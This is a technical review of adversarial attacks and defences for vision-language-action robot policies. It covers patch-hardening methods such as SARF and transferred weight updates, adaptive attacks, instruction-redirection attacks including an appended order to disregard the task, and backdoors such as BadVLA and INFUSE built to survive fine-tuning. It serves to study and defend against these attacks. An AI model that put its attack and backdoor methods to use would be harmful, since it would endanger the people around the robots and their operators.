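The paper probably took 20 of its average failure rates for EDPA-AF from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. These rates cover clean images, random patches, UADA, UPA and EDPA across the four suites. All 20 match the earlier figures to the decimal place, which would almost never happen in independent runs, although most of the reported spreads differ. If the averages were reused, SARF's lead over EDPA-AF on the older attacks rests on a comparison between two laboratories' tests, and only the AGSD results for EDPA-AF are new.

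Later figures from the same group support this concern. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues report unchanged success rates for SARF under EDPA, 74.6% on Goal and 46.0% on Long, but much higher rates than before for EDPA-AF. SARF's lead therefore shrinks from 48.5 to 14.2 points on Goal and from 37.2 to 18.4 points on Long. Under AGSD the gap remains large, with EDPA-AF succeeding 2.8% of the time on Goal and 1.0% on Long.

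The November paper also makes the adaptive result harder to understand. It reports SARF's success under AGSD as 73.0% on Goal and 43.2% on Long. It does not label these patches adaptive, which by its own convention means they come from the original policy. The August figures, for patches re-optimised on SARF, were almost the same, at 73.5% and 43.2%. Taken at face value, re-optimising gained the attacker nothing. Re-optimising EDPA, however, lowered the success of a hardened OpenVLA-OFT on Goal by about 11 points.

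SARF may have removed the weakness this attack exploits. Alternatively, the search may have stalled, since a defence can make gradients uninformative without removing the underlying weakness. It is also possible that one of the papers describes its patches incorrectly. Starting the search from many random patterns, and from a patch that defeats the original policy, would help distinguish these explanations, as would reporting how much attention the re-optimised patch attracts.

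In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested SARF only on OpenVLA, because its attention from action tokens to image regions is easy to access. They say that anyone applying SARF to policies with diffusion or flow-matching decoders would first have to find an equivalent pathway. In π0, for example, the action expert runs ten times for each plan, so a defender would have to decide which of those runs to match.

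### VLAGuard and independent evidence

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, extend the method. Both also worked on SARF. Their attack, VASA, adds a smoothness term to AGSD so that the patch prints better. Their defence, APFT, adds a fourth loss to SARF's three, which compares how attention changes from one camera frame to the next:

$$L_{\text{time}} \propto \sum_{t}\big\|\omega_t \odot (\Delta\hat P_t - \Delta P_t)\big\|_2^2$$

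Here $\Delta P_t$ is the change in the frozen copy's attention since the previous frame, $\Delta\hat P_t$ is the same change in the copy being trained, and $\omega_t$ gives more weight to relevant regions. Training aims to stop attention from staying on a patch after being drawn to it, and uses windows of four frames.

With this loss, OpenVLA failed 25.9% of the time on average under re-optimised VASA patches, and 51.4% of the time on Long. Without it, the average was 28.6%, the same as SARF's, so the benefit is small. On the PiPER arm, in 2,000 trials over five tasks and four conditions, the original policy succeeded 23.0% of the time under a printed patch, compared with 40.6% with EDPA-AF and 67.4% with APFT. Some of the remaining failures occurred when the arm completely hid the target object, which no change to the encoder can fix. VLAGuard also varied the patch size in simulation, and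 the undefended OpenVLA already failed 70% to 80% of the time when the patch covered 2% of the view.

These results should not be counted as a second confirmation of SARF, because at least some entries are probably misplaced. VASA's failure rates on the three undefended policies match AGSD's in all 12 combinations of policy and suite, although the attacks differ. The VLAGuard paper also lists EDPA-AF's failure rates on Long as 51.5% under UPA and 54.0% under EDPA, but the other paper reports those figures for SARF.

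No other group appears to have tested SARF. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work. Two independent papers are relevant to the mechanism, but neither attacks a SARF-trained encoder.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, looked for traces of UADA patches inside π0.5 and the smaller policy SmolVLA. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature switched on when a patch came into view. Damping that feature when a detector found a patch raised π0.5's success on Long from 26.0% to 32.4%, the best of four results. Damping it all the time with no patch present cut success from 54.4% to 35.2%. A patch thus leaves a recognisable trace in the backbone, but suppressing the trace repairs little of the damage, which is some reason to stop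 the patch earlier, in the encoder.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenVLA's weights unchanged and uses its attention to find suspicious regions, which are cleaned up before the policy acts. This raised success under UADA from zero to 52.9%, and success across four attacks, none of them AGSD, ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. Attention therefore helps locate a patch, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the gripper and the object being moved also attract strong attention, so they have to discount the arm's known position before looking for a patch. SARF avoids this ambiguity during training because the frozen copy provides the attention pattern for the same scene without the patch.

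## Reusing a hardened encoder update on other tasks, and attacking it again

EDPA-AF and SARF harden one policy at a time. OpenVLA has a separately fine-tuned policy for each of the four LIBERO suites, so a defender using either method has to train four encoders, plus another for every new job. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues asked whether a defender could train on a few tasks and reuse the result on others. They also tested the hardened policies against fixed and adaptive attacks, and the policies did much worse against the adaptive ones.

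### The defence update as a difference in weights

Take a source policy $i$ whose encoder has weights $\theta_i$ before hardening and $\theta_i^R$ after. The defence update is the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^R - \theta_i$$

It contains one number for every weight in the encoder. To protect a target policy with encoder weights $\theta_T$, the defender adds the update to them:

$$\theta_T^{\text{new}} = \theta_T + \Delta_i$$

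The target keeps its own backbone and action decoder. The defender needs access to the target's weights but doesn't train the target further or make patches for its task.

The idea comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which showed that differences in weights can work like analogies. If A is to B as C is to D, then adding B − A to C approximates D. For encoder hardening, A is the plain source encoder, B the hardened source encoder, C the plain target encoder, and D the hardened target encoder that nobody has trained. In one of the paper's language experiments, a small model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. It reached 88.6% accuracy after training on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. The analogy reached 89.9%, closing about half the gap without any Yelp labels.

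To see when this could work for a defence, suppose that the update is small enough for the encoder's output to change roughly linearly:

$$E_{\theta_T+\Delta}(v) \approx E_{\theta_T}(v) + J_T(v)\,\Delta$$

The matrix $J_T(v)$ describes how the features of image $v$ respond to each weight. A good update barely changes the features of a clean image, so $J_T(v)\Delta$ is close to zero. On $v'$, the patched version of $v$, it reverses the change that the patch made to the features, so $J_T(v')\Delta$ is close to $E_{\theta_T}(v) - E_{\theta_T}(v')$. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this kind of selectivity weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial reason that adding weight differences works.

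Hardening the source encoder gives $\Delta$ these properties for the source's own matrix, $J_i$. They carry over to the target only if the target's matrix, $J_T$, is similar to $J_i$. There is some reason to expect this, because both encoders started from the same public encoder. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) argues that robot fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and less varied data, so the encoder largely keeps its pretrained visual representation. The paper uses this argument to design attacks, but it applies equally to defence.

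The suites also share weaknesses. When Xu and colleagues made patches from Spatial images, OpenVLA-OFT failed 71.8% of its Goal tasks, close to the 80.8% it failed with patches made for Goal. If the same patch can break both policies, a repair made for one might also help the other.

Policies with different encoders can't share an update, since their weights don't correspond. Ilharco and colleagues only combined models that had started from the same pretrained weights, so having the same architecture may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues therefore made separate updates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

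### Why averaging two updates weakens them

Zhang and colleagues tested their updates from Spatial and Object on Goal and Long. With EDPA patches in both camera views, adding the Spatial update raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. The Object update raised it to 80.0% and 60.6%. Averaging the two updates gave only 76.6% on Goal, which is worse than either update alone, and 62.0% on Long.

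They suspected that the average was too short. If the updates have lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, their average $\bar\Delta$ has length

$$\|\bar\Delta\| = \tfrac12\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + 2r_1r_2c}$$

This equals the average length, $r_{\text{src}} = (r_1+r_2)/2$, only if both updates point in the same direction. Otherwise parts of them cancel. The proposed method, SN-TRV (Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector), keeps the direction of the average and stretches it back to the average length of the sources:

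$$\Delta_{\text{SN}} = \lambda\,\bar\Delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r_{\text{src}}}{\|\bar\Delta\|}$$

When $r_1 = r_2$, the factor simplifies to

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

so it is 1 for updates in the same direction and √2 for updates at right angles.

The reported figures fit these formulas. The two updates have an average length of 10.600 and a cosine of 0.0942. If their lengths are equal, their average should have length 10.600 × √(1.0942/2) = 7.840, and Zhang and colleagues report 7.841. The scaling factor should be √(2/1.0942) = 1.352, as they report. Allowing for rounding, the two lengths can't differ by more than about 5%, so SN-TRV adds about 68% of each update, while the plain average adds 50%.

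The cosine is surprisingly small for two updates that defend against the same attack. Ilharco and colleagues found that weight differences for unrelated tasks are usually almost at right angles, and they speculate that this is why they can be added without much interference. The overlap here is still far greater than chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions have a cosine of almost exactly zero. But if each update consists of a shared part and a part specific to its suite, and these parts are all at right angles to each other, the shared part has a length of only about 3.3, compared with 10.6 for the whole update.

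The parts of the updates specific to Spatial and Object seem to add robustness too, even on other suites. The average of the two updates retains the whole shared part. If only that part provided robustness and the rest were noise, the average should do at least as well as either update alone, but on Goal it did worse than both.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other multiples of the average. The table gives success rates in per cent with both cameras attacked.

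| Multiple of the average | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 76.6 | 62.0 |
| 1.25 | 91.8 | 74.6 |
| 1.352 (SN-TRV) | 95.4 | 79.4 |
| 1.414 | 93.6 | 76.2 |
| 2 (sum of both updates) | 74.2 | 54.4 |

SN-TRV did best on both suites, but its lead over a multiple of 1.414 is within sampling error. Adding both updates in full makes the combined update too large, and also reduces clean success to 86.4% on Goal and 76.8% on Long. Ilharco and colleagues choose such multiples using held-out data from the task, whereas SN-TRV needs only the source updates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sources' average length may not be right for every target. In simulation, they tested the rule with one pair of sources and two target suites, so the best multiple might differ for another pair.

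Which weights the update changes matters as well as its length. Another version divided the encoder's weights into 51 groups and kept the average update only for the 26 where the Spatial and Object updates agreed most. Scaled up to SN-TRV's length of 10.600, this partial update reached 89.4% on Goal and 70.6% on Long, 6 to 9 points below SN-TRV, so the updates to the groups with less agreement must also be useful.

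### Results with patches in one or both views

The table compares SN-TRV with EDPA-AF trained directly on each target suite. All figures are OpenVLA-OFT success rates in per cent, and the patches were optimised on the original target policy.

| Suite | Encoder | No patch | Main view | Wrist view | Both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97.2 | 88.8 | 61.4 | 22.2 |
| Goal | Plain average | 94.6 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 76.6 |
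| Goal | SN-TRV | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| Goal | EDPA-AF | 96.4 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Long | Original | 93.2 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 10.0 |
| Long | Plain average | 90.4 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 62.0 |
| Long | SN-TRV | 92.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 79.4 |
| Long | EDPA-AF | 92.6 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 85.2 |

With both views attacked, SN-TRV recovered 98% of the lost success on Goal and 83% on Long, compared with 99% and 90% for EDPA-AF. SN-TRV therefore achieved nearly all of EDPA-AF's benefit on Goal without training on Goal. SN-TRV's clean success was at most 0.8 points below the original policy's.

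On Goal, the two patches together lower the undefended policy's score by 75.0 points, while their separate effects add up to only 44.2 points. A test with only one patched view would make this policy look much safer than it is.

Transferring an update saves a modest amount of computation per policy for EDPA-AF, because its 50,000 training steps per target run only through the encoder and projector. It saves more for SARF, whose training also passes through the backbone. In both cases someone still has to harden the source policies, and Zhang and colleagues leave that computation out of their comparison.

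### What happens when the attacker optimises again

Let $\delta_0$ be the patch used in a fixed attack. If $S(\theta, \delta)$ is the policy's success rate with encoder weights $\theta$ and patch $\delta$, then

$$\min_{\delta}\, S(\theta^R, \delta) \;\le\; S(\theta^R, \delta_0)$$

The defender needs to know the policy's success rate under the worst patch for the hardened encoder. The success rate under a fixed attack can't be lower than this, so testing with a fixed attack can overstate the protection but never understate it.

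The difference can be large because patches are often tuned to one set of weights. For instance, the patches Xu and colleagues made for the base model lost more than half their effect on OpenVLA-OFT, even though it had not been trained to resist patches.

For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues optimised new EDPA patches on each defended policy. They made a patch for each camera separately, then used both together. These are success rates in per cent, followed by the share of lost success recovered under the adaptive attack:

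| Suite | Encoder | Fixed | Adaptive | Share recovered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 22.2 | 22.2 | – |
| Goal | Spatial update alone | 87.2 | 72.6 | 67% |
| Goal | Plain average | 76.6 | 61.4 | 52% |
| Goal | SN-TRV | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79% |
| Goal | EDPA-AF | 96.2 | 85.4 | 84% |
| Long | Original | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| Long | Spatial update alone | 68.6 | 34.6 | 30% |
| Long | Plain average | 62.0 | 28.6 | 22% |
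| Long | SN-TRV | 79.4 | 46.6 | 44% |
| Long | EDPA-AF | 85.2 | 43.8 | 41% |

On Goal, both defences do somewhat worse but still recover most of the lost success. On Long, EDPA-AF's success rate falls by almost half, and the share of lost success it recovers drops from 90% in the fixed results to 41%, so the fixed results alone would overstate its robustness.

SN-TRV's 2.8-point lead over EDPA-AF on Long is within sampling error, which Zhang and colleagues in effect concede by not claiming general superiority. Still, the reused update seems to withstand the adaptive attack about as well as one trained on the target.

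Longer tasks give the patch more chances to cause a failure, but this probably isn't enough to explain the poor result on Long. If a Long task were as hard as two Goal tasks in a row, clean success would be 0.972², or 94.5%, which is close to the actual 93.2%. Under the adaptive attack, EDPA-AF would reach 0.854², or about 73%, but it reached only 43.8%. Something else about Long probably makes the hardened encoder easier to attack, and the paper doesn't explain it.

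Even the adaptive figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. EDPA measures its loss at the encoder's output, where EDPA-AF was trained to resist attack. It also optimises the two patches separately, so it can't search for a pair that misleads the backbone together. An attack with its loss at the robot's actions could search for such a pair, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run one against these encoders.

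Reusing an update could also help the attacker. If a company adds the same update to all its policies and the update leaks, an attacker can add it to the public base model and optimise patches against that hardened model, without ever seeing the company's own policies. These patches would probably do more damage than fixed patches and less than fully adaptive ones, but there seems to be no published test of this.

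### Protection carries over along with its gaps

EDPA-AF gives OpenVLA almost no protection against AGSD, the patch attack that pulls the policy's attention to the patch. SARF does much better. Zhang and colleagues made updates from both defences to see whether this difference would survive the transfer. These are OpenVLA's success rates in per cent under fixed patches:

| Suite | Encoder | No patch | EDPA | AGSD |
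|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Goal | EDPA-AF, trained on Goal | 77.2 | 60.4 | 2.8 |
| Goal | SN-TRV from EDPA-AF | 74.4 | 59.2 | 2.0 |
| Goal | SARF, trained on Goal | 79.0 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Goal | SN-TRV from SARF | 76.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 |
| Long | Original | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | EDPA-AF, trained on Long | 51.0 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Long | SN-TRV from EDPA-AF | 52.2 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
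| Long | SARF, trained on Long | 53.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Long | SN-TRV from SARF | 52.0 | 44.0 | 43.2 |

The transferred encoders behave almost exactly like the ones trained on the target. Under AGSD, the success rate is 0.8% to 2.0% with updates from EDPA-AF, while with updates from SARF it is 71.8% on Goal and 43.2% on Long. Rescaling an update makes it stronger but doesn't make it protect against attacks its training didn't cover.

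The SARF result is more surprising because SARF trains the encoder to preserve a particular backbone's attention, and each suite's OpenVLA policy has its own fine-tuned backbone. An update fitted to the Spatial and Object backbones still worked with the other two. This suggests that fine-tuning for a new suite doesn't much change which features the backbone attends to, though the paper doesn't measure this directly.

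Transferred updates from EDPA-AF lowered OpenVLA's clean success rate by 4.8 points on Goal and 1.6 on Long. Its success rate under attack improved by far more, but the loss still matters because it would affect a rarely attacked robot on every task.

### Two very different figures for EDPA-AF

EDPA-AF's 60.4% on Goal and 27.6% on Long conflict with the original paper's 26.1% and 8.8%. The most likely explanation is that the original tests used re-optimised patches and the later ones used fixed patches, but this is still a conjecture, and Xu and colleagues' project page doesn't settle it.

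The adaptive results on OpenVLA-OFT give a rough check. Optimising the patches again on that model reduced EDPA-AF's success to 89% of its previous value on Goal and 51% on Long. To explain the discrepancy on OpenVLA, re-optimisation would have to reduce success to 43% of its previous value on Goal and 32% on Long. A larger reduction is plausible because OpenVLA has only one camera and no joint readings to fall back on, but the reduction needed on Goal is much larger than OpenVLA-OFT's results suggest.

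A weaker attack in the later paper could also explain the discrepancy, though there is some evidence against this. On the undefended OpenVLA-OFT, where EDPA does not reduce success to zero, the two papers report similar success rates under attack. On Goal, the rate was 19.2% in the original paper and 22.2% in the later one, and on Long it was 13.6% and 10.0%. The attacks on the hardened OpenVLA could still have differed.

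Oddly, the discrepancy is also limited to two results. The November paper gives 18 success rates for the original, EDPA-AF and SARF versions of OpenVLA on these two suites. Fifteen match those Zhang and colleagues published in August, one differs by half a point, and EDPA-AF's two results under EDPA changed substantially. This would fit if the group had copied the original figures in August and run its own test with fixed patches in November.

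If the conjecture is right, success rates with the transferred updates could drop just as much under an adaptive attack, since they were close to EDPA-AF's under fixed patches. Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive EDPA results for OpenVLA.

### π0 and a physical arm

With SN-TRV, π0 completed 89.8% of Goal tasks under EDPA, up from 49.6%, and 71.4% of Long tasks, up from 32.8%. EDPA-AF trained on all four suites reached 89.4% on Goal and 72.6% on Long. Clean success fell by 1.0 point on Goal, but by 5.2 points on Long, from 81.0% to 75.8%.

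This looks like an easier test of transfer than the ones on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Zhang and colleagues made both π0 updates by hardening the same clean checkpoint, once with Spatial images and once with Object images. That checkpoint also seems to have been the target. If so, adding the Spatial update to it gives back the encoder hardened on Spatial, and the result would show that hardening on some suites' images helps on others, but not that an update fits an encoder with a different training history.

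Zhang and colleagues also attacked π0 with printed EDPA patches on a PiPER arm with two cameras. Each target task received updates from two other tasks, and each task had 100 trials per condition. The single-update column averages the results of adding each update separately. All figures are percentage success rates.

| Task | Original, no patch | Original, patch | Single update, patch | SN-TRV, patch | EDPA-AF, patch |
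|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82.0 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Open drawer | 70.0 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Stack cube | 64.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| Long task | 56.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

SN-TRV recovered 53% of the lost success and EDPA-AF recovered 59%. EDPA-AF was slightly ahead on all four tasks, but the difference between the averages is within sampling error. Both recovered much less than in simulation, where they regained 80% or more of π0's lost success.

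A single update recovered only 15% on the arm, though in simulation the Spatial update alone recovered most of π0's losses. Real scenes vary more in lighting and viewpoint, so one task's images may not cover enough of that variation, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't report clean success rates for the hardened policies on the arm or mention optimising the printed patches again. With SN-TRV, the arm still failed more than half its tasks when a patch was in view.

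## Attacks through the instruction and through tampered weights

Every attack so far has entered through the camera. An attacker can instead change the written instruction and leave the image untouched, and a hardened encoder then has nothing to repair. In the policy $A = f(E(v), t)$, the attacker replaces the instruction $t$ with $t'$. With $E_0$ as the original encoder and $E_R$ as the hardened one, the two policies' responses to the altered instruction differ by at most

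$$\|f(E_R(v), t') - f(E_0(v), t')\| \;\le\; L_f\,\|E_R(v) - E_0(v)\|$$

The right-hand side depends only on how far hardening has shifted the features of a clean image, and defences such as EDPA-AF try to keep that shift small. So the better a hardened encoder preserves normal behaviour, the more closely the defended policy's response to a malicious instruction matches the original policy's. The policy also processes the same text at every step, so an altered word affects it throughout the task, like a patch that stays in view.

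### Making the robot fail, or move as the attacker chooses

Some instruction attacks only make the robot fail. Others make it perform specific movements, which could be dangerous, or complete a different task from the one its user wanted.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through the instruction on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Their baseline was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an existing method that needs the model's weights. It finds the word to which the attack's loss is most sensitive, tries replacements, keeps the most damaging one and repeats. Their own method limits this search to one type of change at a time. They also tried simple additions to the instruction that need no access to the model. The table shows average failure rates in per cent.

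| Change to the instruction | Needs gradients | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any replacement words (GCG) | yes | 79.23 |
| Vaguer references to objects | yes | 74.11 |
| Weakened or swapped attributes, such as colour | yes | 56.40 |
| Negations or comparisons | yes | 52.32 |
| Blurred spatial terms | yes | 39.88 |
| Meaningless code added at the end | no | 82.26 |
| An order to disregard the task added at the end | no | 71.31 |
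| A misleading role added at the start | no | 40.54 |

The code-like text did as much damage as the gradient search, so an attacker who can write to the command channel may not need access to the weights.

The paper doesn't report a failure rate without an attack. OpenVLA normally fails about 23.5% of LIBERO tasks, so the weakest attacks may add only 16 or 17 percentage points. The reported percentages are also consistent with samples of 24 to 42 attempts per suite, which would give standard errors of up to 10 points.

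Not every failure is a fault in the policy. If someone changes "red" to "blue" in an instruction, a robot that obeys perfectly will fail the original task. Yan and colleagues found that failures on the Spatial suite became more common as the altered instruction's meaning moved further from the original. Some of this increase is expected from a robot that follows instructions.

An attack that controls the robot's movements is more worrying than one that only disrupts them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones and colleagues sought this control by adding text found by GCG to OpenVLA's instructions. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues write in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that this text produced low-level actions of the attacker's choice and kept doing so over many steps as the camera view changed.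 According to Yan and colleagues, text optimised on one model could also work on another.

A chosen movement can be harmless or harmful depending on what is in the robot's path. Much of the other work on unsafe commands, such as BadRobot, is about robots directed by a general language model, so it is less clear how far those results apply to VLA policies.

### Redirecting a whole task with a few characters

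Making a robot arm repeat one movement is much easier than making it complete a different task. To put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove, the robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release in the right order. Puthumanaillam and colleagues showed that one slightly altered instruction, set before the robot starts, can make it complete a different task.

They required the altered text to stay close to the original and still read as the original command. It could not name the attacker's target or tell the robot to ignore anything. The search for such a text works as follows:

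1. Run the policy with the honest instruction and with a direct instruction for the attacker's target, and record what the camera sees.
2. For each recorded view, compute the policy's action under both instructions.
3. Score candidate texts by how much closer their actions are to the target actions than to the honest ones.
4. Run the best candidates, add the views they lead to, and search again.

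The last step matters because a candidate changes what the robot will see later. Puthumanaillam and colleagues express this as a bound on how far the robot strays from a path that reaches the attacker's target. If $d_k$ is its distance from that path at step $k$, then

$$d_{k+1} \;\le\; \alpha\,d_k + L_u\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the difference at step $k$ between the robot's action and the one that would serve the attacker, $L_u$ bounds how much an action changes the scene, and $\alpha$ bounds how much an existing deviation grows in one step. With $\alpha$ = 1.1 and 20 steps, a difference at the first step counts about six times as much as one at the last.

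The attack counted as successful only if the robot reached the attacker's target and failed the original task. On LIBERO, it succeeded 91.8% of the time against OpenVLA, 93.9% against OpenVLA-OFT and 97.5% against π0.5. Across nine models, the lowest success rate was 82.8%, and successful attacks changed an average of 3.4 characters. The attack also worked on a small physical arm, where success at the original task fell sharply.

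These rates cover only cases where the robot could complete both the original and the target task when asked directly. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the original tasks and 69.4% of the target tasks, so the attack would have succeeded in between 42% and 64% of all cases. The search also ran in the same fixed scene as the final attack. An attacker would therefore need to try commands on the policy in that scene or in a good simulation of it, whereas an EDPA patch works across many scenes.

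Puthumanaillam and colleagues also replaced π0.5's internal activations for the altered destination word with those from the original instruction. The robot's first actions then stopped resembling the attacker's target. The same replacement at ordinary words such as "put" had little effect. The attack thus works through the backbone's representation of the altered word, which the image encoder does not produce, so changing the encoder would not help.

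Cleaning up the text before it reaches the policy helps much more. On π0.5 in the Goal suite, spelling correction reduced the attack's success from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved tasks reduced it to 7.4%, while the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success. But with an approved list, the policy can no longer accept open-ended instructions, and an attacker might get past a particular spelling corrector by rerunning the search with the corrector in place.

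### Attacking the image and the instruction together

An attacker with access to both the image and the instruction can alter them jointly. Yan and colleagues did this by using EDPA's second loss, which rewards changes in the similarity between image regions and words, to alter the words as well as the image. The average failure rate was between 95.56% and 100%. However, in the same study an image patch alone, placed on the robot's arm, made OpenVLA fail every task, so these results can't show that also altering the text makes the strongest image attack more effective.

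They do raise the question of whether a robust encoder would weaken the image half. It should, up to a point. If $v'$ is the attacked image, the total change in the action is at most

$$L_{t'}\,\|E_R(v') - E_0(v)\| \;+\; \|f(E_0(v), t') - f(E_0(v), t)\|$$

Hardening the image encoder reduces the left-hand term but does not change the right-hand one. Even if the encoder completely blocked the image attack, the attacker could still use a text attack. One such attack, GCG, made OpenVLA fail 79% of its tasks when used alone.

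The factor $L_{t'}$ measures how strongly the backbone amplifies feature errors when it processes the altered instruction. EDPA-AF's loss ignores the instruction, and SARF stabilises attention only for the instructions used in its training, so an attacker could look for wording that makes the backbone unusually sensitive to the remaining feature errors. No one appears to have tried a joint attack on a hardened encoder, so the size of this effect is unknown.

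### Backdoors in the encoder

A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until it sees a trigger that the attacker chose during training, such as a particular mug on the table. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 80% for attacks on the visual pathway that poisoned only 5% of the data.

*BadVLA*, one of the earliest such attacks on VLA policies, plants the trigger on the image side. With $v^*$ as an image that contains the trigger, the loss in *BadVLA* (2025) has the form

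$$\|E_\theta(v) - E_0(v)\|_2^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\|E_\theta(v^*) - E_\theta(v)\|_2^2$$

where $\alpha$ is now a weight that balances the two terms. This is close to EDPA-AF with one sign reversed. Both keep clean features near their original values, but EDPA-AF pulls the features of clean and altered images together, and this loss pushes them apart. Training reduced the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes the image side and trains the rest of the policy on clean data. The backbone never learns what to do with the triggered features, so the robot's movements go wrong when they appear. Attack success averaged 96% to 98% across three triggers.

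Encoder-only tuning has some chance of working against a backdoor of this kind. Replacing the encoder with a trusted copy of the public one would remove the planted response, but also whatever the encoder had learned from robot training. Fine-tuning in the style of EDPA-AF could work if the training images contained the trigger, but the defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is. EDPA's search might find a similar pattern, since it looks for the one that shifts the features most. It might just as easily find a different pattern and leave the trigger working, especially if the trigger is a solid object rather than a flat patch.

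Using the policy's own encoder as the frozen reference can also preserve a backdoor. If the trigger appears in the defender's supposedly clean images, the tampered reference produces corrupted features for them, and training uses those features as targets.

### Backdoors in the backbone, and ones that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor planted in the backbone is harder to block by changing the encoder. Suppose the backbone has learned to misbehave whenever it receives the features of a blue mug. An encoder that represents the mug correctly will set off the backdoor, however well it resists adversarial patches. To prevent this, the encoder would have to leave the mug out of its features, and the robot could no longer pick it up when asked.

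Users often fine-tune a downloaded policy for their own robot, which might erase a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed INFUSE, a backdoor attack meant to survive this fine-tuning. They first measured which parts of the policy change least during ordinary fine-tuning. The image encoder, the projector and the language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action decoder and the network that processes joint readings. They then trained the backdoor into those stable parts and froze the others.

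After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, the attack's success rate on OpenVLA was 95.3%. This rate is the share of normal task success that the trigger destroys, reduced if the tampering also harms performance without the trigger. The rate was 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues spread the backdoor over the whole model, and 10.8% when they put it only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. On a physical Franka arm, the rate was 79.8%, but the robot's average task success was only 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it.

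In *BadVLA*'s own tests, 91% to 98% of the attack's effect survived further fine-tuning, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7%. They object that *BadVLA* assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. That assumption may explain the gap, but they also found that the encoder hardly changes during fine-tuning, which should have helped a trigger planted there to survive.

None of these papers tests encoder-only tuning against a backdoor. In the closest test, Zhou and colleagues reset up to 20% of the policy's modules, and the INFUSE backdoor's success rate fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. Compressing the images or adding noise was hardly more effective. INFUSE trains the encoder and backbone together, so replacing the encoder would remove part of the backdoor, but it is unclear whether the rest would still work.

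Work on ordinary vision-language models gives a reason for doubt. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) attributes their backdoors to triggers that draw attention away from the text, rather than to low-level visual patterns. SARF trains against a similar diversion of attention, but it uses adversarial patches, so it might not work when the trigger is an ordinary object. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small image region whose removal returns the policy's internal uncertainty to normal. This reduced attack success on OpenVLA and π0.5 without retraining.

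Some triggers bypass the image encoder entirely. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe one such attack, State Backdoor, whose trigger is the arm's starting joint position. They also describe DropVLA, whose trigger combines a visual patch with particular words. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors at runtime, includes DropVLA in its tests. DropVLA needs both parts of its trigger, so an encoder that suppressed the patch might disable the attack even if the words still reached the policy.

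### Which kind of access an attacker is likely to have

Encoder hardening can still be worthwhile if the camera is the input that attackers are most likely to reach. An attacker with a finished patch only has to put it where the robot will see it, which a visitor could do in a shop or a hospital corridor. To alter the instruction, the attacker needs control of whatever sends the robot its commands, which in a warehouse may be a locked-down program with a fixed list of tasks. Someone who broke into that program could simply order the wrong task, which the policies tested by Puthumanaillam and colleagues carried out 69% to 95% of the time. Their subtle redirection attack matters mainly where a person or a filter checks the commands.

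A short command is also easier to check than a camera image, because software can compare the command with a list of approved tasks, while no one can list every acceptable image. A visual defence plus a simple text check might therefore protect a robot with a fixed set of commands against most attacks an outsider could try.

The command channel may be as exposed as the camera if a household robot takes spoken requests, or if its instructions come from a program that summarises messages from strangers. An attack through the instruction can also be easier to prepare. Making a patch requires the encoder's weights, a similar public model or a very large number of queries, while some of the additions to the instruction that Yan and colleagues tested needed no access to the model and still caused failure more than 70% of the time.

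To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get tampered weights or data into the supply chain once. After that, anyone who puts the trigger object on the table can set off the backdoor, possibly by accident if the object is as common as a mug.

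## Training the whole policy, and defences that leave the encoder unchanged

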